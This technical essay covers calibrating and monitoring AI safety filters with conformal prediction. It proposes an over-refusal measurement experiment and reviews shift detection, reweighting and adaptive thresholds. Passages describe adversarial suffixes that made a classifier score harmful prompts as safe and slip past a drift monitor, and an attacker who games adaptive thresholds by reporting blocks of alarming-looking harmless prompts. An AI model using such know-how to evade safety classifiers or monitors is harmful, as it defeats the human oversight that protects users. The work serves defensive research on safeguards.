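Real harmless prompts that look alarming would be better calibration data. Collecting them requires people to read and label logs. Labels from a deployed system would also let it keep adjusting its threshold, as *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) does for a prompt monitor.

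### A design for the missing measurement

The following experiment would measure the gap between instruction datasets and over-refusal benchmarks and test how far weighting or Mondrian calibration can reduce it.

1. **Choose and freeze the filter.** Check its training and reference data for prompts from the datasets in the experiment. MTK uses Alpaca, Dolly and OR-Bench, and the original training set of Latent Guard mixes Alpaca with safe prompts from XSTest. Exclude such filters or retrain them without these sources.

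2. **Prepare the ordinary prompts.** Draw 4,000 prompts from Dolly, remove duplicates and have people replace any that are harmful. Split them at random into 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for a control. Do the same with Alpaca as a separate experiment, because a model wrote its prompts and people wrote Dolly's.

3. **Set the threshold.** At α = 0.05, it is the 1,901st smallest of the 2,000 calibration scores. Record it before scoring any other prompts. Repeat the experiment at α = 0.01, where Reflex-Guard's scores suggest that the threshold may be far below the filter's default.

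4. **Measure coverage on harmless prompts.** Apply the threshold to the control, the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a random sample of 2,000 from the whole of OR-Bench, and 2,000 labelled harmless prompts from real traffic. Report OR-Bench's hard subset separately, and have people check the labels of a sample of the blocked prompts.

5. **Compare each result with the control.** This cancels most of the effect of an unlucky calibration draw. If pass rates are near 95 per cent, sampling error hides a difference of less than about three points on XSTest and about one and a half on the OR-Bench sample. A single XSTest feature has only 25 prompts, so its pass rate would have a standard deviation of more than four points.

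6. **Measure what the filter catches.** Use harmful prompts on the same topics as the harmless ones, such as the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, along with current jailbreaks. According to tairc, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in OR-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.878 across models, so a filter that passes more harmless prompts may well catch fewer harmful ones.

7. **Test the repairs.** Split the OR-Bench sample in half. Use one half, without its labels, to estimate weights for the Dolly prompts, and report the effective sample size and how often the threshold is infinite. For Mondrian calibration, fix the sorting rule in advance and set the thresholds first on Dolly alone, then with the labelled OR-Bench half added to the calibration data. Also set a plain threshold on that half. Measure coverage for all of these on the other half.

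8. **Compare the repairs at equal coverage.** Raise the original Dolly threshold until it passes as many of the held-out OR-Bench prompts as each repair does. Weighting or Mondrian calibration is worth its extra complexity only if it then catches more harmful prompts than this simple adjustment.

9. **Repeat the random splits.** A hundred repetitions would show how much the gap and each repair depend on the calibration draw. Keep the real-traffic prompts out of every step that sets a threshold.

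10. **Check the benchmark against real traffic.** Sort the real prompts with the same rule and compare pass rates within each category. If 80 per cent of alarming-looking OR-Bench prompts pass and 92 per cent of alarming-looking real ones do, the benchmark exaggerates the problem for those users. If the rates agree, a developer can combine them with the share of each category in their own traffic to predict coverage before deployment.

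## Detecting shift and adjusting thresholds after deployment

An experiment before deployment measures the coverage gap only on prompts that the developer thought to collect. After deployment, the developer still has to notice when the calibration no longer applies and find a threshold that does. Unlabelled traffic is often enough to detect the problem, but finding a new threshold generally requires labels, because the same unlabelled prompts can be consistent with very different thresholds.

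### P-values over time

The conformal p-value, which SConU computes from entropy to reject unfamiliar questions, can also be used to test for shift over time. It can be computed from any score, as the share of examples, counting the calibration examples and the new one, whose scores are at least as high as the new example's. The prediction set consists of the answers whose p-values exceed α. If there is no shift and no scores are tied, the p-values of the true answers are uniformly distributed, so about 5 per cent are 0.05 or less.

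Computing the true answer's score requires a label, but a monitor can use any number that depends only on the input, such as a filter's harm score. If the monitor uses harm scores, the reference scores must come from all traffic, including harmful prompts.

One small p-value is weak evidence, so a running test accumulates evidence in the form of a bet. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by κ·p^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. This factor averages 1 when p is uniform, so without shift the expected wealth after the next prompt equals the current wealth. A process with this property is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. **An alarm at a wealth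 of 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off without a shift, however long the test runs.**

This requires each p-value to be uniform given all the earlier ones. Ranking each example among all its predecessors achieves this, because the newest example's rank gives no information about the order of the others. Ranking every example against one fixed calibration set does not, because if that set happens to contain unusually low scores, all later p-values tend to be small.

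The test also becomes slow to react after a quiet period. With κ = 0.3, wealth typically shrinks by about 40 per cent per prompt when nothing has changed. After 100 such prompts, it would take about 25 p-values of 0.01 to bring wealth back to 1. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) therefore starts a new bet at every prompt and keeps the latest 50. The alarm goes off when any of them reaches 50/0.05 = 1,000. With 500 reference scores, three consecutive prompts scoring outside the whole reference range are enough to trigger it.

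Leong's version raised false alarms on at most 1 per cent of unshifted streams. This rate is optimistic, because he drew those streams from the same 500 scores he used as the reference. He also ranks new scores against a fixed set, so he does not claim the guarantee from Ville's inequality.

### An alarm from empty prediction sets

Prediction sets can reveal a severe shift without labels or an extra test. An empty set never contains the true answer, so without shift, at most a share α of sets are empty on average. If many more are empty, the data are not exchangeable.

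In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) tested six language models that sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. Li fine-tuned and calibrated each model on one dataset and ran it on another, then repeated the test with the datasets swapped. In all 12 cases, 96 to 100 per cent of the prediction sets were empty, and none of the 2,000 test examples was covered. On data from the same source as the calibration data, about 4 per cent of sets were empty.

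The models may still have been accurate. LLaMA-3 8B ranked the right category first for 77 per cent of the new examples in one direction. But during calibration it had given its answers probabilities close to 1, so its threshold was set at 98.6 per cent, and no correct answer in the new data reached that level.

Coverage can fail even when few prediction sets are empty. In Hu and Su's experiments, when fabricated peers misled language models, some sets contained only one answer, which was wrong. Some scores also make empty sets impossible. For example, if the score is the difference between an option's probability and the highest probability, the most likely option always stays in the set.

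### How quickly a monitor notices a change

Most of Leong's results come from a simpler monitor. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 harm scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov distance between them exceeds a limit. He set the limit using 50 streams without shift.

He tested this in 800 configurations, combining four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. A configuration counted as a success if the first alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without a change produced no alarm. This happened in 694 configurations, or 86.8 per cent. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every shifted stream, so all 106 failures were due to false alarms.

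The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one, but it varied with the classifier and the shift. For Llama Guard, the monitor took 28 prompts to detect harmful requests with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimised to fool a classifier) and 94 to detect requests rewritten in Singlish. For DeBERTa, a much smaller classifier, the delays were 37 and 32 prompts. A limit tuned on one classifier may therefore work poorly on another.

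The monitor raised false alarms in 2 to 9.5 per cent of the unshifted 500-prompt streams. At those rates, a service that handles 500,000 prompts a day and restarts the monitor every 500 prompts would have roughly 20 to 95 false alarms a day. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent, so the reference sample has to resemble real traffic, including its ordinary variety.

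The changes in the main test were also unusually easy to detect, because the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the monitor reached an 80 per cent detection rate only when at least 20 per cent of prompts had shifted. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a shift in 4 per cent of prompts, but needed about 930 prompts to do so.

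The running bet did not solve this problem. In one simulation with Llama Guard, where the share of shifted data rose gradually to 20 per cent, the bet detected 13 per cent of the changes and the window comparison detected 97 per cent.

A developer also can't tell from an alarm whether the coverage gap has grown. A wave of harmful prompts changes the distribution of scores, but a filter's false-positive guarantee still holds if the harmless prompts stay the same. Conversely, an attack can succeed without changing the scores noticeably. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that made DeBERTa score them as safe, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

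### Reweighting after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a system could use weighted conformal prediction to correct itself after an alarm. He trained a classifier on the safety model's internal representations to separate old prompts from new ones, and limited the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10. The nominal coverage level was 90 per cent. Each cell below gives coverage after the shift, first without weights and then with them.

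| Safety classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 39.5% → 78.5% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 36.5% → 37.0% | 79.0% → 81.0% | 90.0% → 90.0% |
| Llama Guard | 17.5% → 19.0% | 54.0% → 56.0% | 63.0% → 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.0% → 19.5% | 69.0% → 76.5% | 47.0% → 53.0% |

On paraphrased prompts, the error rate after reweighting was still 21.5 per cent for DeBERTa and 63 to 81 per cent for the other three, against a target of 10. For those three, the classifier separated the old and new prompts perfectly, and every calibration prompt received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the calibration data as they were. **The effective sample size was then 300 out of 300, which looks ideal but meant that the reweighting had done nothing.**

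The small gains that remained came at least partly from the weight of the new prompt, which Leong fixed at 1. The 300 calibration weights add up to 30, so the new prompt gets 1/31 of the total weight. This raises the threshold from about the 90th to the 93rd percentile of the calibration scores, whatever the new prompts look like.

Reducing the representations to 32 numbers before training the classifier stopped the weights from collapsing. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard and 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again. Leong did not test whether the reduction also restores coverage under the other kinds of shift.

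Even these improvements are hard to interpret. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift, and correct weights would not have guaranteed coverage. Leong also did not report set sizes, so some of the gain may have come from sets that contained both labels.

### Adaptive conformal inference

If the correct answer becomes known after each prediction, a system can adjust its threshold without estimating the shift at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed replacing the fixed error rate α with a working level αₜ that changes after every example:

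αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The system computes each threshold as usual, using αₜ in place of α. A miss lowers αₜ and loosens the next threshold, while a success raises αₜ and tightens the threshold slightly. At α = 0.1, it takes nine successes to reverse the change in αₜ from one miss.

Suppose a filter has 99 calibration scores, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, and receives several harmless prompts that look unusually alarming. Each harmless prompt it blocks lowers αₜ by 0.045, and each one it lets through raises αₜ by 0.005.

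| Harmless prompt | αₜ | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest score | blocked |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th smallest score | blocked |
| 3 | 0.010 | highest score | passed |
| 4 | 0.015 | highest score | blocked |
| 5 to 12 | −0.030, rising to 0.005 | infinite | passed |
| 13 | 0.010 | highest score | |

The third wrongful block makes the threshold infinite for the next eight harmless prompts, so any harmful prompt that arrives during that period also gets through. A smaller step size makes such swings less likely but slows the response to a real change.

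The long-run guarantee requires no assumption about the data. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives a short proof that treats the threshold as infinite when αₜ is negative and accepts nothing when αₜ exceeds 1.

1. The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the system keeps every answer and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the system keeps none and must miss, so the level falls. No single step is larger than γ.
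2. Adding up the first T updates gives αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T.
3. Dividing by Tγ shows that the average error rate minus α equals (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(Tγ), again with t = T.
4. Since the working level starts at α and stays within its range, the average error rate differs from α by at most (max{α, 1 − α} + γ)/(Tγ).

We can check the third step against the table. Three of the first 12 prompts were blocked, an error rate of 25 per cent, which is 15 points above the 10 per cent target. The formula gives the same excess, (0.10 − 0.01)/(12 × 0.05) = 0.15. After 1,000 harmless prompts with γ = 0.05, the average false-positive rate must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10 per cent. With γ = 0.005, it must be within 18 points.

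The same identity gives the number of extra wrongful blocks needed to adapt in the running example. To reach 90 per cent coverage on the system administrators' prompts, the filter must pass 95.7 per cent of the calibration mix, so αₜ has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.043. With γ = 0.005, this takes about 11 more wrongful blocks than the target allows. With γ = 0.05, it takes about one, but the threshold fluctuates much more.

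### What the long-run average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage holds only on average over the stream, so the guarantee is weaker than the usual one. As with CoFact's bound, a period with too few errors can offset one with too many. A filter that ignored the prompts and blocked every tenth one would also satisfy the guarantee.

Like marginal coverage, the average hides differences between categories. A developer could keep a separate working level for each category. The bound would then apply to each category, with T equal to the number of harmless prompts in it, so the bound would take a long time to become useful for a rare category.

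Combining the update with better weights may not help much. Opoku and Banahene gave more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one, and tested this on streams built from MMLU, TruthfulQA and a collection of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Their proof about the long-run average holds for any weights, so that average can't show whether the weights are good. Just after a shift, the method's error rate was, on average over streams, within 0.55 percentage points of that of adaptive conformal inference at equal sharpness. DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès that combines several step sizes, did at least as well in most settings.

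All these methods require feedback, which is a serious obstacle for a filter. To update αₜ correctly, the developer must know whether each prompt was harmless, including those the filter allowed. If the developer learns only about wrongful blocks, through complaints, αₜ can only fall and the filter gradually stops blocking anything. An attacker could also exploit the update by sending harmless prompts that look extremely alarming and reporting each block.

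### Labels for one prompt in twenty

A safety monitor often sends some prompts to a human reviewer and classifies the rest itself, so it receives correct labels only for the prompts it sends to the reviewer. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* presents a method for this situation, online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ), which reduces the need for labels but still requires some.

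1. Fix a list of possible thresholds before deployment.
2. For each prompt, ask for the label with a small probability ε and make no prediction. The choice is random and does not depend on how difficult the prompt looks.
3. When a label arrives, work out how every threshold on the list would have done. A threshold earns nothing if its set would have missed the true label, and otherwise earns more the tighter it is.
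4. Divide each threshold's loss by ε, to make up for the prompts without labels.
5. For the remaining prompts, draw a threshold at random, with much higher probabilities for those that have done well so far.

One label therefore evaluates all the thresholds, including those that the system has never used. With M thresholds, T prompts and ε = T^(−1/3), the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

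where β is a setting between 0 and 1 that trades coverage against set size. Here coverage counts each request for a label as a miss. The guarantee allows any sequence of prompts that is fixed in advance, but not an attacker who reacts to the system's decisions.

The experiment used WildGuardMix, a collection of plain prompts and adversarial rewrites. A small language model trained only on plain prompts sorted them into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. Its accuracy fell from 0.785 on plain prompts to 0.591 on adversarial ones.

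On the 6,404 adversarial prompts, with 64 thresholds and β = 0.75, coverage was 72.1 per cent and the average set contained about three of the 14 classes. Excluding the 5.4 per cent of prompts sent for labelling, coverage was about 76 per cent. With eight thresholds, coverage was slightly higher, but the average set contained almost six classes. A set that contains "safe" and two kinds of risk still doesn't determine whether a filter should block the prompt.

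For comparison, adaptive conformal inference received the label of every prompt. It produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest given that OCPQ used about a twentieth of the labels.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 32 thresholds and 6,404 prompts, the formula subtracts 25 percentage points, so even β = 1 guarantees only 75 per cent coverage. Reducing the subtraction to five points would take about 840,000 prompts. The WildGuardMix test also ran plain and adversarial prompts as separate streams, so it does not show how quickly the method would react if a stream changed from one type to the other.

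### Declining to answer when the questions change

A chatbot can get feedback more easily, because users can mark an answer as right or wrong without supplying the correct one. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses such ratings to decide when a model should say "I don't know". Its method, ExAUL, answers only if a confidence score reaches a threshold, and is designed to keep the share of its answers that are wrong below α.

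Like OCPQ, it draws thresholds at random, favouring those that have done well. A single rating again gives information about many thresholds. If a user marks an answer as wrong, the system would have made the same mistake with any threshold at or below the answer's confidence score. If the system declines to answer, it would also have declined with any threshold above the score.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 on a stream of 30,000 questions that switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, a harder collection of real search queries. They set a 10 per cent limit on wrong answers. A simpler version, which learned only about the threshold it had used, made many more errors immediately after the switch, while ExAUL kept the overall error rate under control. Another language model rated the answers and agreed with human annotators about 92 per cent of the time.

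The overall rate, however, includes all the easy questions from before the switch. In longer streams of 60,000 questions, Lee and colleagues varied the share of Natural Questions. When TriviaQA came first, GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7.2 per cent if Natural Questions made up the last 20 per cent of the stream, and 11.1 per cent if they made up the last 80 per cent.

Across these tests, which also included Llama-3.1-8B and streams that mixed the two sets throughout, the error rate was roughly 5 to 7 per cent on TriviaQA and 16 to 21 per cent on Natural Questions. Someone who asked only the harder kind of question would therefore see an error rate about twice the limit, even while the average for the whole stream stayed below it.
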